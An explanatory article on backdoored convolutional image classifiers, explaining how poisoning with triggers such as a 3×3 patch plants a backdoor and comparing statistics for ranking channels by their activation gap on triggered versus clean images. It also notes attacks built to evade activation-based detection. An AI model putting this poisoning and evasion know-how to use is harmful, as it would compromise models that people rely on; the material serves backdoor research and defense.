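# Ranking convolutional channels by the difference in their activation on triggered and clean images

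## Backdoors, channels and the idea of an activation gap

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that sends any image carrying a particular mark to a class the attacker chose. The classifier behaves normally on all other images, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect a backdoor. Researchers call the mark the trigger and the attacker's chosen class the target class. A triggered image is a clean image with the trigger applied.

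If a trigger changes a network's prediction, something inside the network must respond to the trigger. A direct way to find it is to run the same images through the network with and without the trigger and measure how much each internal unit's output changes. In convolutional networks, the natural unit is the channel, the output of one learned filter, and the amount it changes is its activation gap. Claims that a backdoor sits in a handful of channels are usually based on ranking one layer's channels from the largest gap to the smallest. The number of channels identified depends on several choices in the method.

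### Planting a backdoor with a small patch

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who outsources training to a firm and receives a finished network. The firm can add anything to the training set, while the user can only test the result.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) stamped a 3×3 patch, nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, on 10% of their training images by default and changed the label of those images to class 0, airplane. They then trained the network in the ordinary way. A stamped frog and a stamped truck now both have the label "airplane"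 and share almost nothing but the patch, so the network can lower its training error by learning that the patch means airplane. It still learns what frogs and trucks look like from the other 90% of the images.

Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy, the share of clean test images that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Zheng and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class from the success rate, because even a network without a backdoor would assign nearly all of them to that class, with or without a patch. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are airplanes, so if airplane is the target class, including them would give such a network a success rate of about 10%. For the patch attack, Zheng and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% whether they poisoned 1%,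 5% or 10% of the training images, with clean accuracy between 93.86% and 95.03%.

Patches are only one kind of trigger. Four attacks recur in work on channel rankings, the first three of which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe by their triggers:

- BadNets uses a fixed patch, as above.
- Blend mixes a second picture, a Hello Kitty pattern, into the whole image.
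- WaNet warps the image so slightly that people do not notice.
- The Trojan attack works backwards from the network: the attacker picks certain neurons, optimizes a trigger that drives them up, and then retrains the network to tie the trigger to the target class.

The Trojan attack is an unusual case for channel ranking because the attacker chose some of the strongly responding neurons in advance.

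The benchmark in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) gives an idea of how well the other three attacks work. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues trained backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, using two poisoning rates for each attack, and also trained a benign model. All the models use ResNet-18, the network design Zheng and colleagues used.

| Model | Training images poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
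|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | none | 94.7% | – |
| BadNets | 5% | 94.5% | 100% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Blend | 5% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| WaNet | 5% | 93.4% | 98.5% |
| WaNet | 2% | 93.5% | 95.3% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, which would be 150 images of the full training set, the patch still works every time. WaNet lowers clean accuracy by a little over one percentage point and the patch hardly lowers it at all, so a user who checks only clean accuracy would probably accept all six backdoored networks.

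The attack's success rate also affects how to interpret a ranking. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to keep the network's internal activations similar for triggered and clean images, had a success rate of only 30.1% in the same benchmark at 5% poisoning. If the trigger barely changes the channel activations in such a model, the attacker may have hidden the backdoor well, or the model may not have learned it. Tajalli and colleagues treat models with low success rates as a separate case for this reason.

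### From pixels to channels

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and outputs another stack. The first layer's input is three grids, which hold the red, green and blue values of the image. The layer has a set of filters, each a small block of learned weights that is as deep as the input stack and commonly 3×3 in height and width. At every position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath them and adds up the products. The sums from one filter fill one output grid, which is the feature map of one channel. A layer with 64 filters therefore has 64 channels.

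Papers use the word "neuron" inconsistently. Strictly speaking, a neuron is a single position in the grid, and Gu and colleagues use the word that way when they explain that all neurons in a channel share the same filter. Many other papers call the whole channel a neuron. In *Fine-Pruning*, for example, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain that to "prune a neuron" in a convolutional layer is to reduce its output channels by one.

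Batch normalization usually follows the convolution. It subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. In a finished network they are stored constants, so the step is a fixed linear adjustment, and Zheng and colleagues therefore treat a convolution and its batch normalization as a single linear layer. The learned scale differs from channel to channel, so a gap of 2.0 can be large for one channel and small for another.

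The second operation is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because of ReLU, a channel can output only zeros on clean images and some positive values on triggered ones.

ResNet-18 stacks layers of this kind in four stages, with shortcuts that add a block's input back to its output. The stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, while the grids get smaller. In the version that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, the last stage ends with 512 feature maps of 4 by 4 numbers each. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean, leaving 512 numbers per image. The final linear layer computes a score for each class from those numbers:

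score of a class = bias + (weight 1 × mean of channel 1) + … + (weight 512 × mean of channel 512)

The class with the highest score is the prediction.

This last step is simple enough to calculate the trigger's effect by hand. Suppose the trigger raises one channel's mean from 0.2 to 2.2, and the weight from that channel to the target class is 0.5. The channel then adds 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the target's score, and summing these products over all 512 channels gives the total change in the score. No other layer allows such a simple calculation, which is a good reason to start with the final channels. Ranking by gap alone is limited, however, because a channel with a large gap can still contribute little to the target prediction if its weight to the target class is close to zero, or if it raises the other classes' scores just as much.

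A gap by itself does not show that a network has a backdoor. Pasting a patch onto a photograph changes the pixels, which somewhat changes the channel activations even in an ordinary network. To judge whether a gap is unusual, a researcher can train a benign reference model with the same design and the same data minus the backdoor, then run the same triggered images through it.

### Where the ranking came from

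The comparison of clean and triggered activations dates back to the BadNets attack of 2017. Gu and colleagues built a detector for US traffic signs whose trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over clean images, then over triggered ones, and plotted both averages and their difference. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, while the rest looked unaffected.

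They also tested whether these neurons mattered. After retraining the network's later layers to recognize Swedish signs, they measured 61.6% accuracy on triggered Swedish signs. They then repeated the retraining after multiplying the input weights of the three groups of neurons by a constant. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1% with a factor of 20 and to 30.8% with a factor of 100, so the neurons with the visible difference did carry the attack. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4% at the largest factor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons serve only the backdoor. Perhaps they were inactive on clean American signs but slightly active on clean Swedish ones.

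Liu and colleagues made the same kind of plot a year later in *Fine-Pruning*, for a backdoored face-recognition network that distinguished 1,283 people. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified anyone wearing them as one chosen person. It reached 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. The plot shows the average activation of each neuron in the final convolutional layer, with one panel for clean faces and another for faces with the sunglasses. A set of neurons with little activation on clean faces is clearly active on faces with the sunglasses.

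Liu and colleagues removed channels in order of how little they responded to clean inputs, not by the difference in activation between clean and triggered inputs, because a defender has only clean inputs. Across their face, speech and traffic-sign networks, the attack success rate fell sharply only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the last layer's channels. Many of the channels removed first respond to no input, with or without the trigger, so removing them doesn't weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that defeats this ordering by making clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons.

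In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly ranked neurons by the difference in their activation on clean and triggered images. They used the network's second-to-last layer, which was fully connected in most of their networks, so its units were single neurons rather than convolutional channels. They reported that the top 1% of neurons were enough to keep the attack working. They used the ranking to check whether a reconstructed trigger activated the same neurons as the real one, and to prune neurons in order, starting with the largest "activation gap".

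Zheng and colleagues gave the quantity its current name, trigger-activated change (TAC), in 2022. They defined it as the distance between a channel's clean and triggered feature maps, averaged over test images. They proposed finding backdoor channels from the weights alone, using an upper bound (UCLC) on how strongly a channel's output can change when the image changes. They used TAC to check whether channels with a high bound were also the ones whose activations the trigger changed. In their patch-attacked ResNet-18, the two quantities were correlated, and some layers had a few outlying channels with extremely high TAC.

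Tajalli and colleagues still use TAC in their 2026 benchmark, taking the largest value in the final convolutional layer. They did not compute it for the vision transformer they tested, because the measure depends on convolutional channels. The name is now also used for language models, with a different meaning. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines TAC as a vector of each unit's average signed change in activation across a layer, and compares the vector's direction between two triggers. Signed changes can cancel when one input raises a unit's activation and another lowers it. The original measure uses distances, which cannot cancel, so the two results can differ for the same unit.

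### With and without the trigger

All of these rankings except the Fine-Pruning order need triggered images, which divides their users into two groups. A researcher who planted the backdoor has the trigger and can compute every gap directly. They can use the ranking to study how many channels respond, which layers those channels are in, and whether one attack spreads its effect more widely than another.

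A defender who has downloaded a suspicious network typically has its weights and a modest number of clean images, but does not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. Zheng and colleagues state that TAC cannot serve as a defense for this reason. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls it an "oracle metric", meaning that it would guide the removal of a backdoor if the defender could compute it. Defenders therefore use substitutes, such as a reversed trigger that they reconstruct by optimization or a score like UCLC. Researchers judge these substitutes against their own TAC ranking, so any arbitrary choice in that ranking affects the judgement.

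### The procedure in order

For someone who does hold the trigger, the work runs as follows.

1. Pair the images. Take a set of clean images and make a triggered copy of each, so that every comparison is between two versions of the same picture.
2. Choose a statistic that turns the two feature maps of a channel into one number, for instance the difference between their means or the distance between the maps.
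3. Choose a layer, and the exact point in it at which to read the activations, such as before or after ReLU.
4. Choose a normalization. The gaps can stay in raw units, or each can be divided by some measure of how much its channel varies anyway.
5. Sort the gaps from largest to smallest. The sorted list is the ranked profile of the layer.
6. Describe the profile: whether it drops off a cliff after a few channels or slopes down gently across all 512.
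7. Count the channels that account for most of the response, under a stated rule. If six channels had gaps of 9, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first would hold 60% of the total, the first two 87% and the first three 93%. The count would be one, two or three, depending on whether the rule asked for half of the total, 80% or 90%.

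## Choosing the images and the statistic

### Measuring each image with and without the trigger

Pairing each clean image with its own triggered copy makes the trigger the only source of difference between the two sets of activations. Without pairs, differences between the photographs add noise. For example, if a channel's mean activation has a standard deviation of 1 across images, and the trigger raises it by 0.1 on average, then with 100 clean images and 100 different triggered ones, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14, which is larger than the effect. With pairs, only the variation in the change matters. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 100 pairs is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the effect is easy to detect.

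Enough images would solve this problem for a difference of means, but not for a distance between feature maps. Photographs of a frog and a truck produce quite different maps in almost any channel, so the average distance between unpaired maps would mostly measure how much the photographs differ.

### Leaving out images of the target class

If the target class is airplane, a triggered airplane should get the same prediction as a clean one. Its activations show how the network responds to the patch, but not how the patch changes the prediction for an image of another class to airplane. Including triggered airplanes in the average can change the ranking.

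A late layer might have one channel that detects the patch and another that carries evidence for airplanes. Adding the patch changes the first channel by 2.0 on every image. It changes the second by 2.1 on images of other classes but not at all on airplanes, where that channel is already active. Without airplanes, the average gaps are 2.0 and 2.1, so the airplane channel ranks first. One CIFAR-10 test image in ten is an airplane, so including them lowers the airplane channel's average gap to 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89, and the patch detector ranks first.

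Zheng and colleagues exclude these images from the attack success rate, but their definition of TAC refers only to "test samples". It is safer to exclude them from both calculations and report the exclusion. The excluded images are still useful as a separate check. In the example, the patch detector's gap stays at 2.0 on airplanes while the other channel's gap falls to zero, though the difference between real channels is probably less clear.

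The rule does not apply to an all-to-all attack, where the trigger moves each image to the next class in the list, for example from dog to frog. No image starts in its target class, so none needs to be excluded. Zheng and colleagues trained a network with this kind of backdoor on CIFAR-10, and the attack had a success rate of 93.89%.

### How many images to use

The definition of TAC doesn't specify the size of the test set, and the number of examples used in published work varies a good deal. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second 2022 paper by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, plotted the activations of individual channels on 1,000 images with and without the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* averaged signed changes in language models over 50 examples.

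The number of images needed depends on which part of the ranking matters. If a channel's change varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average is 0.14 with 50 images, 0.03 with 1,000, and 0.01 with the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that are not airplanes. Fifty images are enough to identify a channel that changes by 5, but too few to determine the order of two channels that change by 0.30 and 0.35.

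A small sample also raises the lowest scores in any ranking that uses absolute values. A channel whose true average change is zero will still show a small change in a finite sample, and its absolute value is positive. With the same standard deviation of 1 and normally distributed errors, the expected absolute change is about 0.11 with 50 images and 0.025 with 1,000. Across 500 unaffected channels, that adds up to about 56 and 13, respectively. If three backdoor channels each have a gap of 5, they account for about a fifth of the total with 50 images and more than half with 1,000. A rule that counts channels by their share of the total would therefore give very different results for the same network depending on the sample size.

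### The formulas

The following notation covers most of the statistics:

- a(i, p) is the channel's activation on clean image i at position p of the feature map.
- b(i, p) is its activation at the same position on the triggered copy of that image.
- d(i, p) = b(i, p) − a(i, p) is the change.
- n is the number of images and P the number of positions, so P = 16 for a 4×4 map.

The oldest statistic for ranking is the absolute difference of mean activations. Average the channel over all clean images, average it over all triggered ones, subtract, and drop the sign:

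absolute difference of means = | (1/nP) × Σ d(i, p) |

where the sum runs over all images and positions. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, write the pruning order of Neural Cleanse in this form. A neuron in a fully connected layer has a single activation per image, so P = 1. A convolutional channel has a whole map, and the formula averages over its positions as well.

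Removing the absolute value bars gives the signed mean difference:

signed mean difference = (1/nP) × Σ d(i, p)

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* uses this form under the name TAC. Its method uses clean images to estimate the changes in the inputs to the final linear layer. The sign is essential because the method adds the average changes to a clean image's activations to approximate the network's output on the triggered image. A fall in a channel with a negative weight to the target class raises the target's score, just as a rise in a channel with a positive weight does. The sign causes a problem for ranking, however, because sorting from the largest signed value to the smallest puts a channel that falls by 5 below channels that do not respond at all.

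The original TAC of Zheng and colleagues measures a distance for each image before averaging:

TAC = (1/n) × Σᵢ √( Σₚ d(i, p)² )

For each image, the L2 distance between the triggered and clean maps is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every position. The statistic is the average of this distance over the images. Squaring removes the sign, so a drop of 3 counts as much as a rise of 3.

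The L2 distance also suits TAC's original purpose. Zheng and colleagues introduced TAC to check UCLC, which is an upper bound on a channel's Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio between the change in the channel's output and the change in the image. They measure both changes by L2 distance, so a channel's TAC is at most L times the average L2 distance between clean and triggered images. A 3×3 patch changes at most 27 numbers, nine in each color channel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance between the two images is at most √27, or about 5.2, so TAC is at most 5.2 × L. The signed mean difference has no such direct relation to L, and it can be zero even when the maps change a great deal.

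The last simple statistic uses only the highest value in each map:

change in the maximum = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ maxₚ b(i, p) − maxₚ a(i, p) ]

The two maxima can be at different positions, so a channel that peaks at 4 in one corner on the clean image and at 4 in another corner on the triggered image has a change of zero.

### Three channels in three different orders

Three invented channels with 4×4 feature maps show how much the choice matters. Channels A and B are at zero everywhere on clean images.

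- Channel A gains 8 at one position and nothing at the other 15. It could be a detector that responds only where the patch is.
- Channel B gains 1 at all 16 positions.
- Channel C starts at 3 everywhere. The trigger raises the whole map to 6 on half of the images and lowers it to 0 on the other half.

For channel A, the difference of means is 8/16 = 0.5, the L2 distance is √(8²) = 8, and the maximum rises from 0 to 8. For channel B, the difference of means is 1, the L2 distance is √(16 × 1²) = 4, and the maximum rises by 1. Channel C has an L2 distance of √(16 × 3²) = 12 on every image, but its rises and falls cancel, so the difference of means and the average change in the maximum are both 0.

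| Channel | Absolute difference of means | Mean L2 distance (TAC) | Change in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Order | B, A, C | C, A, B | A, B, C |

Each channel ranks first under one statistic, so a researcher who pruned only the top channel would remove a different one depending on the statistic, even with the same network and images.

Small changes to the statistic's definition can also change the ranking. If the researcher took the absolute value of each image's change in maximum activation before averaging, channel C would score 3 instead of 0, and the order would become A, C, B.

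### Why the orders differ

One reason is cancellation. The absolute difference of means can never exceed the mean absolute difference, which is the average of |d(i, p)| over all images and positions. The proof is short. Every number lies between minus its absolute value and its absolute value:

−|d(i, p)| ≤ d(i, p) ≤ |d(i, p)|

Add up these inequalities over all images and positions, then divide by nP. The middle becomes the signed mean difference D, and the two ends become −M and M, where M is the mean absolute difference:

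−M ≤ D ≤ M, and therefore |D| ≤ M

M and |D| are equal only if no two changes have opposite signs. Let R be the total of all rises divided by nP, and S the total size of all falls divided by nP. Then M = R + S and |D| = |R − S|, so |D| is smaller than M by exactly twice the smaller of R and S. In channel C, R and S are both 1.5, so M is 3 and |D| is 0.

Cancellation is most likely when a trigger moves different images in different directions. In the all-to-all attack, a late channel that carries evidence for frogs might rise when the trigger turns a dog into a frog and fall when it turns a frog into a horse. The channel's average gap over all classes could then be close to zero even though it takes part in the attack. Computing the gap separately for each original class or using an L2 distance would reveal this.

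The other reason is that averaging over positions dilutes a local response. The difference of means divides channel A's gain of 8 by 16 positions. On an 8×8 map, the same gain would give a difference of means of only 0.125. The L2 distance would still be 8, because the unchanged positions add nothing to the sum of squares.

A second inequality describes this effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute change on one image is at most the L2 distance divided by √P. Averaging over the images and combining this with the proof above gives:

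|D| ≤ M ≤ TAC/√P

On a 4×4 map, √P is 4. The three quantities are 0.5, 0.5 and 2 for channel A, all 1 for channel B, and 0, 3 and 3 for channel C. Any difference between the first two comes from cancellation. The last two are equal if every position changes by the same amount on a given image, and they differ most if only one position changes. Calculating all three therefore shows why a channel ranks high on one list and low on another.

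The same formula gives larger maps a higher TAC when a response is spread out. A uniform change of 1 gives a TAC of 4 on a 4×4 map and 32 on a 32×32 map, so comparing raw TAC values between layers with different map sizes can mislead.

TAC also responds to changes in an activation's position. Suppose a clean map has a single activation of 8, and the trigger moves it to a neighboring position. The mean and the maximum stay the same, but the L2 distance is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. WaNet's warping shifts edges slightly, so a high TAC under WaNet may partly reflect features that have moved but that the network still uses normally. Running the same triggered images through a benign reference model would show how much of the distance comes from movement alone.

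### Testing the maximum on traffic signs

The interest in the maximum comes from an experiment on German traffic signs. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a backdoored AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on the GTSRB dataset, which has 43 classes of sign, 34,799 training images and 12,630 test images. The trigger was a small square. They examined the 128 channels of the final convolutional layer on four versions of the images: clean, with the original trigger, with a trigger they reconstructed by optimization, and with both triggers.

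For each version, they plotted histograms of three norms of the activation maps. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute activations, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute activation. Adding a trigger raised the largest observed value of each norm, most noticeably for L∞.

A local response would produce this pattern. If a map has an activation of 1 at all 16 positions and a trigger adds 8 at one of them, the L1 norm rises by 50%, from 16 to 24. The L2 norm more than doubles, from 4 to about 9.8, and the L∞ norm rises from 1 to 9. If the trigger added 1 at every position, all three norms would double. The result therefore suggests that this small square caused strong responses in small parts of some maps. It gives less reason to prefer the L∞ norm for a trigger such as Blend, which covers the whole image.

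Xu and colleagues compared the norms of separate maps, whereas TAC is the norm of the difference between two maps. If a single activation moves to another position, every norm of the map stays the same, but TAC is large. The L2 norms of paired maps cannot differ by more than TAC, so a large difference between them implies a large TAC, but TAC can also be large when the norms are similar.

They then removed channels whose L∞ norm exceeded a threshold. They started at 32.3, the highest value on clean images, and gradually lowered it.

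| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success, original trigger | Attack success, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 96.91% | 81.61% | 74.36% |
| 7 | 95.21% | 48.42% | 40.87% |
| 6 | 91.38% | 42.99% | 35.90% |

At a threshold of 7, the attack still worked on nearly half of the images. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced clean accuracy by almost four points and lowered the attack's success rate by only about another five. The channels with the highest peaks clearly contributed to the attack, but other channels sustained much of it. A threshold on the norm can also remove a channel that has high peaks on clean images but hardly responds to the trigger, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Ranking channels by the change in their maximum would avoid removing such channels.

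The method did much worse in a later comparison. Zheng and colleagues ran L∞ pruning on backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, as a baseline for their own defense. It reduced the success rate of the all-to-all patch attack from 93.89% to 6.67%, but the other six attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time, including 100% for the ordinary patch attack with one target class. These results depend on the defense's pruning threshold as well as on the norm, so they do not show that the maximum would rank channels badly for a researcher who has the real trigger and paired images.

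### Comparing whole distributions

All the statistics so far average over the images. In their second 2022 paper, Zheng and colleagues kept one number per image, the maximum of the channel's feature map, and compared its distribution on clean and triggered images. They took the maximum before ReLU because ReLU would distort the distribution. The two distributions almost coincided in a typical channel of their backdoored ResNet-18 but formed two separate peaks in a typical backdoor channel.

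They identified backdoor channels by an independent test, removing one channel at a time. A channel counts as a backdoor channel if removing it sufficiently lowers the network's error on triggered images, measured against the images' true labels. This tests the channel's effect on the attack, whereas an activation gap only measures how the channel responds.

They model a channel's values on a poisoned dataset as a mixture of two normal distributions:

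(1 − ρ) × N(μ, σ²) + ρ × N(μ̂, σ̂²)

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are those on triggered images. The assumption is that μ and μ̂ are far apart in backdoor channels and nearly equal in all others.

One of their two scores is the differential entropy of the mixture, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They first rescale each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among all distributions with that standard deviation, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, about 1.4 in natural-logarithm units. If 10% of the images carry the trigger and it shifts a channel's activation by five of its clean standard deviations, the entropy falls to about 1.1. Low entropy therefore indicates a channel that could separate triggered images from clean ones. Computing the score doesn't require paired images or knowing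 which images carry the trigger, but the data must include triggered images.

The other score needs only clean images and the constants stored in batch normalization. During training on poisoned data, the layer records a mean and variance that include the triggered images. If the clean images give a noticeably different mean and variance, the channel is suspicious. Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

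divergence = ln(σ_BN/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_BN)²] / (2σ_BN²) − 1/2

For this score, μ and σ come from the activations of clean images at all positions, not from the maxima, and μ_BN and σ_BN are the stored values. For example, a channel might have a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered images, with a variance of 1 on each. If 10% of the images are triggered, the mixture has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25, and the divergence is about 0.28.

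For both scores, they removed the channels that lay more than three standard deviations from their layer's average in the suspicious direction. Across the same seven CIFAR-10 attacks, pruning by the entropy score left success rates between 0.61% and 8.90%, and pruning by the batch-normalization score left rates between 0.64% and 7.03%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. The batch-normalization score is the fairer comparison with L∞ pruning, because the entropy score uses the poisoned training set. Pruning by the batch-normalization score removed the ordinary patch attack and Blend with as few as 10 clean images, but needed more for an attack that uses a reflection as its trigger. Larger samples mainly made the results more stable.

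These results support the assumption that many backdoor channels have clearly separated distributions. The assumption would still exclude channel C, because its mean is 3 on both clean and triggered images, so μ and μ̂ are equal. Plotting the values would show the difference, since all the clean images are at 3 and the triggered ones are at 0 or 6.

Comparing distributions can also miss a change, because it ignores which triggered value belongs to which clean image. Suppose a channel's 4×4 map is 0 everywhere on half of the clean images and 6 everywhere on the other half, and the trigger swaps the two values. The clean and triggered distributions are then identical, even though the L2 distance between the clean and triggered maps is √(16 × 6²) = 24 for every image.

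### Matching the statistic to the question

The choice should follow from what the researcher wants to know about the channels.

| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Does the trigger raise or lower the channel's average activation, and by how much? | Signed mean difference |
| How large is that average shift, in either direction? | Absolute difference of means |
| How far does the trigger move the channel's whole map on a typical image? | Mean L2 distance (TAC) |
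| Does the trigger create a stronger peak anywhere in the map? | Change in the maximum |
| Could someone tell triggered images from clean ones by this channel alone? | Comparison of distributions |

The mean L2 distance is the best starting point for counting all the channels that respond to the trigger, because neither cancellation nor a small response area can hide a change. However, it also includes every incidental change, even one that later layers do not use or that global average pooling removes before the final layer. The signed mean difference in the last channels is more useful for explaining the prediction, because the average change in each class's score can be calculated directly from it.

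Papers use the name TAC for different statistics. Under the 2022 definition, channel C has a TAC of 12 and ranks first among the three example channels. Under the definition in *Robust Backdoor Removal*, which cites the 2022 paper as its source, channel C has a TAC of 0. *Robust Backdoor Removal* also uses its TAC ranking as the standard for judging how well defenses find backdoor neurons, so a defense that correctly picked out a channel like C would get no credit.

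## Choosing the layer

Two researchers can use the same network, images and formula and still rank the channels differently, because the ranking also depends on where they read the activations. They have to choose both a layer and a point between that layer's convolution and its output.

### Measuring points within a block

Apart from the first, the convolutions in ResNet-18 come in blocks of two. A block carries out these steps:

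1. The first convolution
2. Batch normalization
3. ReLU
4. The second convolution
5. Batch normalization
6. Addition of the block's input, which arrives through the shortcut
7. ReLU

The constants that batch normalization adds and subtracts cancel out of the gap, which leaves only the learned scale γ and the stored standard deviation σ:

change after batch normalization = (γ/σ) × change before it

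Batch normalization can reorder the ranking because γ/σ differs between channels. Suppose one channel has a gap of 4 after the convolution and a σ of 8, while another has a gap of 1 and a σ of 0.5. If γ is 1 for both, their gaps after batch normalization are 0.5 and 2. It is usually better to measure the gap after batch normalization, since the rest of the network receives only the normalized values.

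ReLU can hide a response completely. In each row below, the trigger raises an activation by 2:

| Clean activation | Triggered activation | Gap before ReLU | Gap after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

ReLU never increases the gap between the triggered and clean activations at a single position, so a channel's TAC after ReLU is at most its TAC before ReLU. The difference of means, however, can increase. If a channel is at 0 on clean images, and the trigger raises it to 3 on half of them and lowers it to −3 on the other half, the difference of means is 0 before ReLU and 1.5 after it.

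A change that ReLU removes cannot affect later layers, so channels that pass the trigger's effect forward should be counted after ReLU. Measuring before ReLU shows how the filter itself responds, even if ReLU then removes that response. Zheng and colleagues measure a channel after batch normalization but before ReLU, while Tajalli and colleagues measure it after the activation function. A channel that moves from −3 to −1 therefore has a positive TAC in the first paper and a TAC of zero in the second.

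The second convolution in a ResNet block needs separate treatment because the block adds the shortcut before applying the ReLU. If the convolution's normalized output rises from −3 to −1 and the shortcut adds 4 both times, the sums are 1 and 3, and the ReLU preserves the full difference of 2.

In a residual block, the shortcut can bring in a gap from earlier in the network. After the addition, a channel's gap is the sum of the gap from the convolution and the gap from the shortcut. If channel 17 of the block's input already has a gap of 2, it will still have a gap of 2 after the addition even if filter 17 of the block's second convolution does not respond to the trigger. A researcher who removes filter 17 will find that the attack works as well as before, and may wrongly conclude that the channel doesn't matter. It is better to measure before the addition when deciding which filters to prune,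 and after the final ReLU when studying what the next block receives.

Channels can also be compared after global average pooling, at the end of the network. The three invented channels from the previous section had TAC values of 8 for A, 4 for B and 12 for C on their 4×4 maps. After pooling, each channel has one number per image, and the average distances are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Channel A, which responds strongly at a single position, drops from second place to last.

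### What early and late channels respond to

Changing pixels alters the activations even in a network without a backdoor, so a large gap in an early channel is weak evidence of one. With a 3×3 filter, each activation in the first layer depends on a 3×3 block of pixels. If the attacker stamps a 3×3 patch away from the edge of a 32×32 image, only 25 of the 1,024 blocks overlap the patch, and only one covers it. The other 999 activations don't change. At the 25 affected positions, an edge-detecting filter responds to the patch much as it would to the edge of a window or a road marking.

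The size of the pixel change matters much less by the end of the network. For the CIFAR-10 networks with 5% poisoning, Tajalli and colleagues report both the average L2 distance between clean and triggered images and the largest TAC in the final convolutional layer:

| Attack | Distance between images | Largest TAC in the final convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 4.92 | 3.05 |
| BadNets | 2.84 | 3.90 |
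| WaNet | 1.42 | 10.7 |

The order is reversed, with WaNet changing the pixels least and having the largest late gap. The TAC values of the three attacks are in the same order at the lower poisoning rates. Activation scales differ between networks, so the exact ratios mean little, but the late gaps clearly depend on more than how much the trigger changes the image.

Late channels are harder to interpret for a different reason: a patch detector and a channel that carries evidence for airplanes can have similar gaps. Clean images of the target class help to tell them apart. For each channel, the researcher computes three averages, as in this invented example:

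| Channel | Clean images of other classes | Clean airplanes | Triggered images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Q | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| R | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

All three channels have a gap of 2.0 and would tie in a ranking. Channel P responds to the patch but not to airplanes. Channel Q responds equally to both, so it probably carries evidence for the target class, and removing it could make the network worse at recognizing real airplanes. Channel R is somewhere in between. A simple ratio expresses the difference:

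(clean target average − clean other average) / (triggered average − clean other average)

The ratio is 0 for P, 1 for Q and 0.5 for R. It becomes unstable when the gap is close to zero, so it is useful only for channels near the top of the ranking. It also can't distinguish a learned trigger detector from an ordinary edge detector, since neither has to respond to airplanes, and telling them apart requires a benign reference model.

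Averaging activations over all clean images can hide a neuron's response to the target class. Wang and colleagues found that the top 1% of neurons in their traffic-sign network had an average activation of 42.86 on random clean images and 304.05 on triggered ones. The network has 43 classes, so if they were equally common, a neuron that reached 300 on every sign of the target class and 0 on all other signs would average only about 7 on clean images. Some of the neurons that seem to respond only to the trigger could therefore be responding to the target class.

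Tajalli and colleagues did compare triggered images with clean target-class images, although they looked at the second-to-last layer as a whole rather than at single channels. They first used t-SNE, a method that compresses many dimensions into a few while trying to keep similar points together. For each original class, they then computed:

(spread of clean target images + spread of triggered images) / distance between the centers of the two groups

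The spread is the average distance from a group's center. A value near zero means the groups are far apart, and a high value means they overlap. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the average over the original classes was 0.574 for BadNets, 0.641 for WaNet and 0.738 for Blend. For Adap-Blend, which is designed to give triggered and clean images similar activations, it was 5.19 at 0.3% poisoning, with an attack success rate of 87.9%.

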